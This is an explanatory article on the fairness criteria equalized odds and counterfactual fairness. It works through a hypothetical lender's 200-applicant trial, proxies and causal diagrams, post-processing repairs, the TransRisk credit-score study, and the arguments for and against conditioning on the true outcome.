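# Equalized odds and counterfactual fairness: judging predictions by what happened or by what would have happened

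## Predictions, outcomes and protected groups

Equalized odds and counterfactual fairness are two criteria for judging whether a predictive model treats people fairly across groups such as races or sexes. Both come from research on machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, which compares a model's error rates between groups. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the other criterion, which compares the prediction a person received with the one that same person would have received as a member of a different group. Lenders, insurers, employers and courts use such predictions, and a wrong one can deny someone a loan, a job or their freedom.

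A lender serves as the example here. It wants to know which applicants will repay, and a model that has learned from earlier loans gives it a forecast for each of them. The notation follows Hardt and colleagues:

- A, the protected attribute, is a trait such as race or sex on whose basis people must not suffer wrongful disadvantage. It takes the values 0 and 1 here, one for each of two groups.
- X is everything else the lender knows about an applicant, such as postcode, savings or length of credit history.
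- Y, the true outcome, is the fact the lender is trying to foresee. Y = 1 means that the applicant repays, Y = 0 that the applicant defaults.
- R, the score, is a number that the model computes from X, and sometimes from A as well. A higher score means that repayment is more likely.
- Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), the prediction, is the yes-or-no answer that the lender derives from the score. It picks a threshold t and sets Ŷ = 1 for everyone whose score exceeds t.

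Anti-discrimination law usually supplies the list of protected attributes, and Kusner and colleagues take that list as given whichever criterion is in use. The true outcome can be a present fact, as when a phone predicts whether the person holding it is its owner, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Loan repayment is a future outcome, which nobody knows on the day of the application. The lender eventually records an outcome in its files, and this recorded outcome may differ from the true one, but for now we treat the two as the same.

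"Positive" means the value 1, which is the good outcome for the lender but not in every setting. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) studied scores that courts use to predict reoffending, where Y = 1 means that a defendant reoffends. A false positive at the bank is therefore a loan to someone who defaults, while in court it is a high-risk label on someone who does not reoffend.

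### A table of 200 applicants

Suppose the lender runs a trial. It writes down a prediction for 100 applicants from each group, lends to all 200 regardless, and waits until every one of them has repaid or defaulted. (In ordinary business it would refuse the applicants with a negative prediction, and would never learn whether they would have repaid.) The invented results are these:

| | Ŷ = 1 (predicted to repay) | Ŷ = 0 (predicted to default) | Total |
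|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repaid (Y = 1) | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Group 0, defaulted (Y = 0) | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Group 1, repaid (Y = 1) | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Group 1, defaulted (Y = 0) | 18 | 42 | 60 |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. It is 70% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, and it does not depend on the model. Real base rates often differ too. In the data from Broward County, Florida, that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years.

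Error rates describe a model's predictions among people with the same actual outcome. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people who receive a positive prediction. This was 56 of 70 repayers in group 0 and 32 of 40 in group 1, or 80% in both. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people who receive a positive prediction. This was 9 of 30 defaulters in group 0 and 18 of 60 in group 1, or 30% in both. Its denominator is the number of people who defaulted, not the number the model predicted would repay. The other 20% of repayers in each group are false negatives, meaning they repaid but received a negative prediction.

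A lower threshold t would turn some negative predictions into positive ones. This could raise both rates and could not reduce either, so a lender can accept more of the good borrowers by also accepting more of the bad ones.

Among people with a positive prediction, 56 of 65 repaid in group 0 (86%) and 32 of 50 in group 1 (64%). Among those with a negative prediction, 14 of 35 repaid in group 0 (40%) and 8 of 50 in group 1 (16%). The model therefore fails predictive parity, which requires that people who receive the same prediction have positive outcomes at the same rate in each group. This definition follows Kusner and colleagues in covering both positive and negative predictions, whereas Chouldechova requires parity only for positive ones.

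All of these percentages are calculated as if the counts were exact. With only 30 defaulters in group 0, an observed false positive rate of 30% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a second trial could easily give 22% or 38%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that audits of small subgroups often flag gaps that are essentially noise. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside and reason about the underlying rates, as this example does.

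### Independence, and independence given the outcome

Two quantities are independent when learning one does not change the probabilities for the other. In the trial, the prediction and the group are not independent, because an applicant from group 0 had a 65% chance of a positive prediction and one from group 1 had a 50% chance.

Now look only at the people who repaid. Among them the chance of a positive prediction was 80% whichever group they came from. Among those who defaulted it was 30%, again in both groups. Once the outcome is known, the group carries no further information about the prediction. This is conditional independence: Ŷ and A are independent given Y. In symbols, where the bar reads "given",

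P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The overall gap of 15 points remains, and the difference in base rates accounts for all of it. In group 0, 70% of applicants had the repayers' 80% chance and 30% had the defaulters' 30% chance, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. In group 1, the same chances apply to a different mix of applicants, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50. Two variables can therefore be dependent overall even when they are independent within every outcome.

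The choice of conditioning variable also matters. In this table, prediction and group are independent given the outcome, but outcome and group are not independent given the prediction, since 86% and 64% differ. Equalized odds conditions on the outcome, while predictive parity conditions on the prediction.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when the share of positive predictions is the same in every group, so Ŷ and A are independent without conditioning on any other variable. Calibration within groups holds when people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require this chance to equal the score, so that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 repay.

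Calibration and predictive parity are similar, and for a score with only two values they require the same equality between groups. Chouldechova points out that a score with more values can satisfy calibration but not predictive parity. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, every group 0 applicant above it scores 0.9, and every group 1 applicant above it scores 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, 90% of the positive predictions come true in group 0 but only 60% in group 1.

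Everything so far follows from the eight inner cells of the table, which give the joint distribution of prediction, outcome and group, or how often each combination of the three occurs. A fairness test that needs only this distribution is a statistical criterion. Hardt and colleagues call it oblivious because it ignores what the features in X are and how the model uses them. Demographic parity, predictive parity, calibration and equalized odds are all statistical criteria. Criteria about scores use the joint distribution with the score in place of the prediction.

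### Leaving the attribute out

A simpler idea is to keep A out of the model. Kusner and colleagues call this fairness through unawareness, under which a procedure is fair as long as it does not explicitly use the protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) summarises American anti-discrimination law as recognising disparate treatment, in which a decision rests on the protected attribute, and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking process produces disproportionate outcomes. A model that is not given A seems safe from the charge of disparate treatment.

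Even when the protected attribute A is left out, other features can carry the same information. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of names on a résumé, which can reveal gender, and a person's browsing history, which can reveal it even though no single item gives much away. Hardt and colleagues call these "redundant encodings", and a feature that encodes A in this way is a proxy for it.

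Suppose that 40 of the lender's 100 applicants from group 1 live in a certain postcode, and only 10 of the 100 from group 0. The odds that an applicant with that postcode belongs to group 1 are then 40 to 10, a probability of 80%. Sharma gives the general rule that the odds of membership after seeing a feature are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of how common the feature is in the two groups. Under this rule, many weak clues can quickly add up to strong evidence. Suppose ten features are each one and a half times as common in group 1 as in group 0, and are unrelated to one another within each group. The odds that an applicant with all ten belongs to group 1 are about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. Few applicants will have all ten, but a model with hundreds of inputs can use many such combinations.

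This can happen without anyone intending it. A learning program uses whatever improves its forecasts, and if group membership would improve them, so will a good substitute. The lender can't always remove the substitutes without making the forecasts less accurate. Length of credit history, for example, helps in judging a borrower but also tends to reveal age. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who observed that criteria relevant to a sound decision are sometimes also reliable proxies for group membership.

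### Causal diagrams, and changing an attribute

The percentages above show that postcode and group go together. They leave open why, and they leave open what would happen if one of them were different. Causal diagrams are a way of writing down assumptions about such matters. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the former directly affects the latter. Arrows may not lead round in a circle. Suppose that the lender's form asks only for postcode and savings, and that the world works like this:

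- A → postcode → R → Ŷ
- A → income → Y
- thrift → savings → R
- thrift → Y

The top line might reflect a history of segregated housing, and the next one employers who pay one group less. A variable is a descendant of A if it can be reached from A by following arrows. Here the descendants are postcode, income, score, prediction and repayment, but not thrift or savings. A missing arrow is also an assumption, and often a stronger one. For example, the lack of an arrow from income to savings means that income has no direct effect on savings, which is hard to believe of any real town.

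There is no arrow from postcode to Y either, so moving house would not make anyone more likely to repay. Yet postcode will predict repayment in the lender's data, because A affects both postcode and the income that repayment depends on. A model without access to A or income will therefore give weight to postcode. This fits the US Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy, which Sharma cites, as a feature that predicts the outcome only through its association with the group.

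In the diagram, applicants with large savings repay more often because thrifty people both save and repay. Putting the same sum into every applicant's account would not change repayment, because no arrow runs from savings to Y. Lenders can therefore use savings to predict repayment, but they can't infer from that pattern what giving people more savings would do. Kusner and colleagues call such a change an intervention, the standard term for replacing whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value, as a randomised experiment does.

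The lender finds positive predictions for 65% of one group and 50% of the other, where the groups differ in the protected attribute A. When A shares no causes with the other variables, which Kusner and colleagues expect of demographic attributes, this observed gap is also the average effect of A on the prediction. But an average across different people doesn't determine the effect of A on the prediction for any one of them.

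An applicant from group 1 scores 0.45, just short of a threshold of 0.5. The lender could compare her with someone from group 0 who has the same postcode and savings. That person also scores 0.45, because the form contains nothing else. Alternatively, the lender could consider what would have happened if she had belonged to group 0. According to the diagram, her savings would be unchanged, but she might well have grown up and settled in another part of town. If the model gives that postcode another 0.10, her score would have been 0.55 and her prediction positive. Kusner and colleagues stress that the two comparisons are different. The lender's files can't provide the counterfactual score, because they record each applicant as a member of only one group. It has to come from the diagram, together with equations that specify how strongly each cause acts.

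A lender satisfies equalized odds if people with the same outcome face the same error rates, whichever group they belong to. It is counterfactually fair to a particular person if it would have treated her the same way had her protected attribute been different.

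## What equalized odds requires

Hardt and colleagues say that a predictor Ŷ satisfies equalized odds with respect to a protected attribute A and an outcome Y if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. The definition covers variables of any kind, including an outcome with several categories or an attribute such as age. When all three variables are binary, it means that the two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

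In the trial of 200 applicants, the lender met both requirements, with rates of 80% and 30% in each group. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) call equalized odds "separation" in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives "disparate mistreatment" as a synonym. Equal false positive rates alone are called "predictive equality".

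Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues treat Y = 1 as the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan, and require that people with this outcome have the same chance of a positive prediction in both groups. The condition does not restrict false positive rates. If the lender had accepted 24 of group 1's 60 defaulters instead of 18, that group's false positive rate would have been 40%, compared with 30% in group 0. This would violate equalized odds but not equal opportunity. Which rate must be equal depends on which outcome is advantaged. In the court setting that Chouldechova studied, Y = 1 means reoffending, and the people with a claim to a favourable prediction are those with Y = 0, so the corresponding condition is equal false positive rates.

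### Scores and ROC curves

Equalized odds also applies to scores, where it requires R and A to be independent given Y. This requirement can be illustrated with the score's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis for each threshold t. At a very high threshold, the lender accepts nobody, which gives the point (0, 0). As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right until the lender accepts everyone at (1, 1). Random guessing gives the diagonal between these two points, and a useful score gives a curve above it.

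Each group has its own ROC curve. A score satisfies equalized odds exactly when every threshold puts both groups at the same point, which makes their curves identical. Any single threshold the lender picks will then produce yes-or-no predictions that also satisfy equalized odds.

Two curves can run through the same points without being identical in this sense, and Hardt and colleagues call such curves matching. Suppose a score has identical curves and someone subtracts 0.1 from it for everyone in group 1. Group 1 would then reach each point at a threshold 0.1 lower. The altered score violates equalized odds, but the lender can correct it by using a threshold of 0.4 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 0.

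### What the definition leaves open

Equalized odds does not require equal acceptance rates. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, write a group's share of positive predictions as π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where π is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

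difference in acceptance = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

For the trial this is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the gap of 15 points found earlier. When base rates differ, the gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, and then the predictions carry no information about repayment. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender whose female applicants repay more often than its male applicants. This lender may turn down men more often and still satisfy equalized odds.

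Overall accuracy can also differ between groups. The model in the trial was correct for 77 of the 100 applicants in group 0 and 74 of the 100 in group 1. It was correct for 80% of repayers and 70% of defaulters in both groups, but group 0 had more repayers.

A predictor can also satisfy the definition and be worthless. A lender that refuses everyone has true and false positive rates of zero in both groups, and one that accepts everyone has rates of 100%. A predictor that is right about every applicant also always satisfies equalized odds. One of Hardt and colleagues' main objections to demographic parity is that it would rule out this perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

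Because equalized odds is a statistical criterion, an auditor can check it without knowing which features the model uses, which is convenient when the model is a trade secret. Relying only on statistics also limits what the check can establish. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that have different causes but give identical results on any test of this kind. They advise investigating a violation rather than treating it as proof of unfairness, and they do not regard a pass as proof of fairness.

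Exact equality is not achievable in practice. Woodworth and colleagues point out that if a sample contains two repayers from one group and three from another, the true positive rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The rates match only if the predictor accepts all five repayers or none. Even if the rates are equal in a large sample, they almost certainly differ somewhat in the population. Auditors therefore check whether the gap, usually defined as the larger of the two differences in rates, is below some tolerance. Woodworth and colleagues prove a formula for how many records are enough to distinguish a gap of zero from a gap of at least 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. It gives about 103,000 if the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up a tenth of the population. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer records would usually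 be enough.

### Repairing a predictor after training

If a lender's model fails the check, Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and change only how the lender uses its output, an approach known as post-processing. The new prediction, Ỹ, may depend on the model's output, the applicant's group and chance, but it may not use X again. The lender needs past records that include outcomes to design the repair, but only the output and group for each new applicant to apply it. The repair therefore uses the group attribute rather than leaving it out.

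Take first a model that gives only yes-or-no predictions. For each group the lender chooses two probabilities. With probability k it keeps a positive prediction, and with probability f it flips a negative prediction to positive. The group's new rates are

- new FPR = k × FPR + f × (1 − FPR)
- new TPR = k × TPR + f × (1 − TPR).

By varying k and f from 0 to 1, the lender can reach every point in a four-sided region and none outside it. The region's corners are (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone; (1, 1), where it accepts everyone; the original pair of rates; and the pair that comes from reversing every prediction.

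Each group has its own region, and equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. The possible solutions are therefore the points where the regions overlap. Among these the lender wants the one with the lowest expected cost. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, write this cost as

cost of a false positive × P(Y = 0) × FPR + cost of a false negative × P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR).

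The expected loss and the constraints are linear in the four probabilities, two for each group, so finding the best repair is a linear program, a standard type of problem that ordinary software solves exactly.

### A worked example

Suppose both groups have a false positive rate of 0.2, but the true positive rate is 0.9 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1. The model misclassifies the same share of defaulters in both groups but recognises more of the repayers in group 0. Group 1's region lies inside group 0's, so the overlap is group 1's region. If half of all applicants repay and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best pair of rates in the overlap is (0.2, 0.7), which group 1 already has.

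Group 0 has to move there. The lender solves

- 0.2k + 0.8f = 0.2
- 0.9k + 0.1f = 0.7

and gets k ≈ 0.771 and f ≈ 0.057. It keeps about 77.1% of group 0's positive predictions, chosen at random, and turns about 5.7% of the negative ones positive. For 100 repayers and 100 defaulters in group 0, the expected numbers are these:

| Group 0 | Positive before | Kept positive | Turned positive | Positive after |
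|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 repayers | 90 | 69.4 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 100 defaulters | 20 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 20 |

About 20 fewer repayers get a loan, and the number of defaulters who get one stays the same. Accuracy in group 0 falls from 85% to 75%, the same as in group 1. Predictions for group 1 don't change, so the repair equalizes the rates only by making predictions worse for group 0, where the model had been more accurate.

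Under equal opportunity, the lender would keep 77.8% of group 0's positive predictions and leave all the negative ones unchanged. The true positive rate would again be 0.7, and the false positive rate would fall to about 0.16. Equalized odds also requires turning 5.7% of the negative predictions positive, which only brings group 0's false positive rate back up to 0.2.

The result also depends on the costs. If a bad loan cost more than three and a half times as much as a missed good loan, the cheapest common point would be (0, 0), where the lender refuses everybody.

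### Thresholds and coin flips

With a score, the lender can turn away the accepted applicants with the lowest scores instead of a random selection. It first sets a separate threshold for each group. If the ROC curves are continuous, this is enough for equal opportunity, because the lender can set each group's threshold to give any true positive rate it wants.

Equalized odds requires both the true and false positive rates to match, so giving each group its own threshold is enough only at a point where the two ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), or only at a point with too many false positives. Hardt and colleagues therefore let the lender use two thresholds for a group. The lender refuses everyone below the lower threshold, accepts everyone above the upper one, and accepts those in between with a fixed probability. The group's rates then lie on the straight line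 between the two corresponding points of its curve. By varying the thresholds and the probability, the lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. If group 0's curve is everywhere above group 1's, the lender randomizes in group 0 to bring that group's rates down to a point on group 1's curve.

With more than two groups, the overlap is the area under every group's curve. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is the one on the lowest curve, so the group for which the score works worst at that rate limits the others.

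Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) collect several objections to this procedure in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* Separate thresholds hold groups to different standards, so a positive prediction means something different for each group. Randomization can give two identical applicants different answers, and the lender then has no reason it can give the applicant it refused. Random decisions also become harder to accept as the stakes rise.

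A lender can sometimes avoid randomizing decisions by tolerating a small gap between groups' error rates. Cruz and Hardt show an example in which exact equality requires randomization, but a tolerance of 5 percentage points lets every group keep a point on the edge of its own region of achievable error rates without randomizing.

### How good the repaired predictor is

Hardt and colleagues prove that training a model without regard to fairness and correcting it afterwards works as well as any other way of satisfying equalized odds if the score is the best possible one, meaning that it equals each applicant's probability of repaying given X and A. A lender can use the score and the group alone to imitate any predictor that satisfies equalized odds, however elaborate its use of the features. For each applicant, the lender draws at random the features of someone with the same score and group,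 and issues the prediction that person would have received. Everyone with this score and group has the same probability of repaying, so the substitution leaves the joint distribution of prediction, outcome and group unchanged, and therefore the error rates and costs as well. The best predictor derived from the score is thus at least as good as any other that satisfies equalized odds.

Real scores are imperfect, and a further theorem bounds how much expected loss this adds. Let d be the largest difference, across all thresholds, groups and outcomes, between the share of people above the threshold under the actual score and the share under the ideal score. If the loss from any one mistake is at most 1, the repaired predictor's expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2√2 × d. If d is 0.02, the added loss is at most about 0.06.

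Woodworth and colleagues show how the method can fail when these conditions do not hold. In one version of their example, half of all people have Y = 1, the attribute A agrees with Y in 95% of cases, and a single feature X agrees with Y in 90%. A program that minimises mistakes and outputs only yes or no will use A as its prediction of Y and ignore X. Its output is the same for everyone in a group, so any repair that satisfies equalized odds amounts to guessing and is wrong 50% of the time. Using X as the prediction would have satisfied equalized odds and been wrong 10% of the time.

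Keeping the score would have prevented this. The probability of a positive outcome is 99% or 68% in group 1, depending on X, and 32% or 1% in group 0. Thresholds of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 reproduce X exactly. But Woodworth and colleagues show that a score can fail in the same way if the model is limited to a few features, because it may then drop X. They conclude that, in general, the training itself has to take equalized odds into account.

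Cruz and Hardt tested whether this happens with real data, using more than 11,000 models. Some came from ordinary training, and others from methods that build fairness into the training data or the training process. In each data set, Cruz and Hardt took the single most accurate model and post-processed it to every size of gap between groups. The results matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. Earlier comparisons had often been unfair to post-processing because they held it to exact equality while allowing other methods a gap. Hardt helped to devise both the method and the test, but the code and results are public. The data were tables drawn from US surveys, where standard methods probably produce scores close to the best possible, and the finding may not carry over to images or text.

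### The credit-score study

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues illustrated their method with a sample of 301,536 TransRisk credit scores from the United States in 2003. The credit bureau TransUnion had produced the scores on a scale from 300 to 850. The protected attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. The study treated people as defaulters if, during the following 18 to 24 months, they fell 90 or more days behind on any of their accounts.

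Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for loans at the best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default. The study therefore imagines a lender that profits from anyone whose chance of not defaulting is above 82%. For this lender, a loan to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a missed loan to someone who does not. Hardt and colleagues computed the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

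| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One per group, at the score where 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everybody, at the score where 82% of people overall do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two per group, with a random decision between them | 80.2% |
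| Demographic parity | One per group, so that the same share of people qualify | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing, but under it black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. Equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit by 7.2% of the maximum, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity.

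Equalized odds cost the lender almost three times as much as equal opportunity because the scores were more accurate for some groups than for others. The ROC curves show that they were most accurate for the white group. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use this accuracy to screen out white defaulters. Under equalized odds, it can screen them out only as well as it screens out defaulters in the other groups, so it has to classify everyone as poorly as the group that the scores predict worst. It also lends more cautiously, which makes loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

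These percentages describe an imagined lender. They also count a default on any account, which is much more common than a default on a particular new loan. At a score of 620, the chance of defaulting on a new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly. The underlying figures are public and are still used as a test case. For example, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses them to apply a form of predictive parity to the black and white groups.

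### What later work found about the cost

Kozodoi and colleagues compared ways of making credit scoring fairer on seven real data sets, and found that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost. Methods that build fairness into training balanced profit and fairness well. This standard is less strict than the exact equality that cost the imagined lender about a fifth of its maximum profit. Their measure of separation is also looser than equalized odds, because it adds the difference in false positive rates to the difference in true positive rates before taking the absolute value. If one group had a higher true positive rate and a false positive rate lower by the same amount, the measure would show no gap.

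Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, applied equalized-odds thresholds to four prediction tasks built from US census surveys. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points across the population, partly because the number of people who received a positive prediction changed. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, is less sensitive to that change. It fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst-off combination of race and sex, so the harm was not concentrated in that group. Tomar attributes the general decline to the geometry described above, in which every group has to move into the overlap.

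Post-processing doesn't always make a model's predictions more equal. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a current implementation from Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, on people whose records weren't used to set the thresholds. The gap between groups narrowed in 15 of 21 combinations of model and data set and widened in the other six. It fell from 0.528 to 0.007 for one model of law-school data, but rose from 0.073 to 0.177 for a model of farm loans that was already close to equal.

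Very small groups can distort such figures. One model's predictions about criminal defendants had a gap of 1.000, the largest possible, but the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 0.296.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to "levelling down", in which a method makes predictions worse for one group without making them better for another. This happened to group 0 in the worked example. Hardt and colleagues accept that the repair can be costly, but they see the cost as a reason for the lender to improve its predictions, and they recommend using the repair only when the lender can't get better features or more data. Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum rate for every group. In the worked example, a minimum true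 positive rate of 0.8 would leave group 0's predictions unchanged and require the lender to accept more people from group 1. If the lender had only the original yes-or-no predictions, it would have to turn a third of group 1's negative predictions positive, which would raise that group's false positive rate from 20% to about 47%.

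## Why equalized odds conditions on the true outcome

Hardt and colleagues conditioned on the true outcome because they saw two serious faults in demographic parity, which ignores it. They credit this criticism to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The lender's trial, in which 70 of 100 applicants repaid in group 0 and 40 of 100 in group 1, can illustrate both faults.

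### Two faults in demographic parity

Suppose the lender has plenty of past records for group 0 and almost none for group 1, and wants to make 40 loans in each. In group 0 it picks 40 people who will repay. In group 1 it can't tell who will repay, so it picks 40 people at random, of whom on average 16 repay and 24 default. The acceptance rate is 40% in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But repayers have a 57% chance of a loan in group 0 and 40% in group 1, while defaulters have no chance in group 0 and a 40% chance in group 1.

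*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls this fault "laziness" and adds that the carelessly chosen group will perform worse than the other. A lender could also do it deliberately. Dwork and colleagues include among their list of abuses doing business with the wrong members of a protected group, possibly to prove a point about the group. Hardt and colleagues note that it can happen without ill will, because the lender has too little data on one group.

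Demographic parity also forbids a perfect predictor when base rates differ. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would accept 70 people from group 0 and 40 from group 1. If it must accept the same number from each group, it makes at least 30 mistakes. With 55 loans per group, for example, it refuses 15 repayers in group 0 and accepts 15 defaulters in group 1. Any other number from 40 to 70 also gives 30 mistakes, and numbers outside that range give more.

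The two criteria are closer in practice than the example suggests, because no real lender has a perfect predictor. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) uses the earlier result that the gap in acceptance rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. This multiplier is between 0 and 1 for any predictor that is informative but imperfect, so the predictions differ less between groups than the outcomes do. Better predictions raise the multiplier, and a perfect predictor reproduces the whole gap.

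### The argument in four premises

These faults are reasons to reject demographic parity, but they don't yet establish that equalized odds is the right replacement. The positive case for it runs as follows:

1. Whether applicants will repay is a legitimate reason to treat them differently.
2. Applicants with the same outcome have an equal claim to a loan.
3. Membership of a group does not make that claim stronger or weaker.
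4. A lender respects equal claims only if the people who have them face the same chance of a mistaken prediction.

So among people with the same outcome, the chance of a positive prediction should be the same in every group, as equalized odds requires.

Repayment is a plausible reason to treat loan applicants differently because a loan that the borrower repays usually benefits both sides. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) explains that equalized odds allows a score to vary with the protected attribute to the extent that the target variable justifies it. Much therefore depends on the choice of target. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook that Hardt wrote with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, describes an employer who looks for applicants likely to accept a low salary. The employer could satisfy equalized odds by identifying such people equally well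 in every group, because the criterion doesn't restrict what the employer predicts.

One could instead compare applicants by their features. Dwork and colleagues require similar predictions for people who are similar for a given task, and assume that a regulator or some other body supplies the measure of similarity. Hardt and colleagues object that a suitable measure can be hard to find. Conditioning on the outcome ties the criterion to the task without anyone having to judge which features matter.

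Equalized odds treats people with the same outcome as having equal claims. Suppose two borrowers have the same job and finances, but one is unexpectedly laid off and defaults while the other repays. Equalized odds puts them in different categories, even though nothing distinguished them when they applied. Drunk driving law takes another approach, as Heidari, Loi and colleagues point out in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*. It punishes equally risky drivers alike, whether or not they cause an accident, because the difference between them is mostly luck. Someone who thinks about loans this way would compare applicants with the same chance of repaying, which favors calibration over equalized odds.

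The objection is weaker when chance plays little part in the outcome. The face a phone scans is either its owner's or someone else's. All owners have the same claim to unlock their own phones, so *Relative notions of fairness* argues that unequal error rates are much easier to condemn in face recognition than in lending.

A wrongful refusal may do more harm in one group than in another. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an applicant who has trouble getting loans elsewhere because other lenders are biased. If such applicants are more common in group 1, equal rates of wrongful refusal will still harm group 1 more. To equalize the harm, a lender would need a lower rate of wrongful refusal for group 1.

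The step from equal claims to equal error rates is most convincing for people who repay. A repayer who is refused a loan loses something she had a claim to, but it is harder to say who is wronged when the lender accepts more defaulters from one group than from the other. *Relative notions of fairness* makes a similar point about bail. Releasing people who will reoffend endangers the public, but the danger depends on how many are released, not on how they are divided between groups. If this is right, the argument supports equal opportunity, and equal false positive rates need a separate justification. Hardt and colleagues describe one, which is that under equal opportunity, white people who would default have a harder time getting loans than people from minorities who would also default. This treats people with the same outcome unequally, but it is a weaker complaint than a repayer's.

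In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) accept that unequal error rates are sometimes wrong, but they think earlier thought experiments show that fairness doesn't require equal rates in every possible case. They would examine whether a particular use of predictions leaves one group worse off than another, which depends on the context.

*Relative notions of fairness* concludes that equal error rates have no direct relationship to any single moral principle, even though one of the inventors of equalized odds co-wrote the book it appears in. It gives a more modest reason to care about error rates, which is that wrongful refusals and detentions burden people, and often their families and neighbourhoods, and a group that bears more of them may fall further behind. On this view, a gap in error rates is a reason to investigate but does not by itself call for any particular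 remedy.

### Who pays for poor predictions

Another argument for equalized odds is its effect on the lender. Hardt and colleagues say their approach moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker, who can reduce that uncertainty by collecting better data.

The worked example from the previous section shows how strong this incentive can be. There the true positive rate was 0.9 in group 0 and 0.7 in group 1, and half of all applicants repaid. Suppose group 0 has 9,500 applicants and group 1 has 500. Without a fairness requirement, a lender that collected enough data to predict group 1 as well as group 0 would gain only 50 good loans, which may not cover the expense. Under equalized odds, a lender without that data must also lower the true positive rate in group 0 to 0.7, which turns away another 950 repayers. Collecting the data would now gain it 1,000 good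 loans, 20 times as many. Hardt and colleagues therefore observe that the cost of predicting a small group badly is not proportional to the group's size.

Equal opportunity gives a weaker incentive of the same kind. A lender with a score can lower the threshold for group 1 until repayers there are approved at the same rate as repayers in group 0. It then also approves more of group 1's defaulters, and the losses on those loans are its reason to improve the score.

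But the 950 repayers in group 0 who lose their loans are harmed as well as the lender, and they can't improve the model. Defaulters who get loans under equal opportunity may not benefit from them, since Weerts and colleagues treat a loan as harmful to a borrower who can't repay it.

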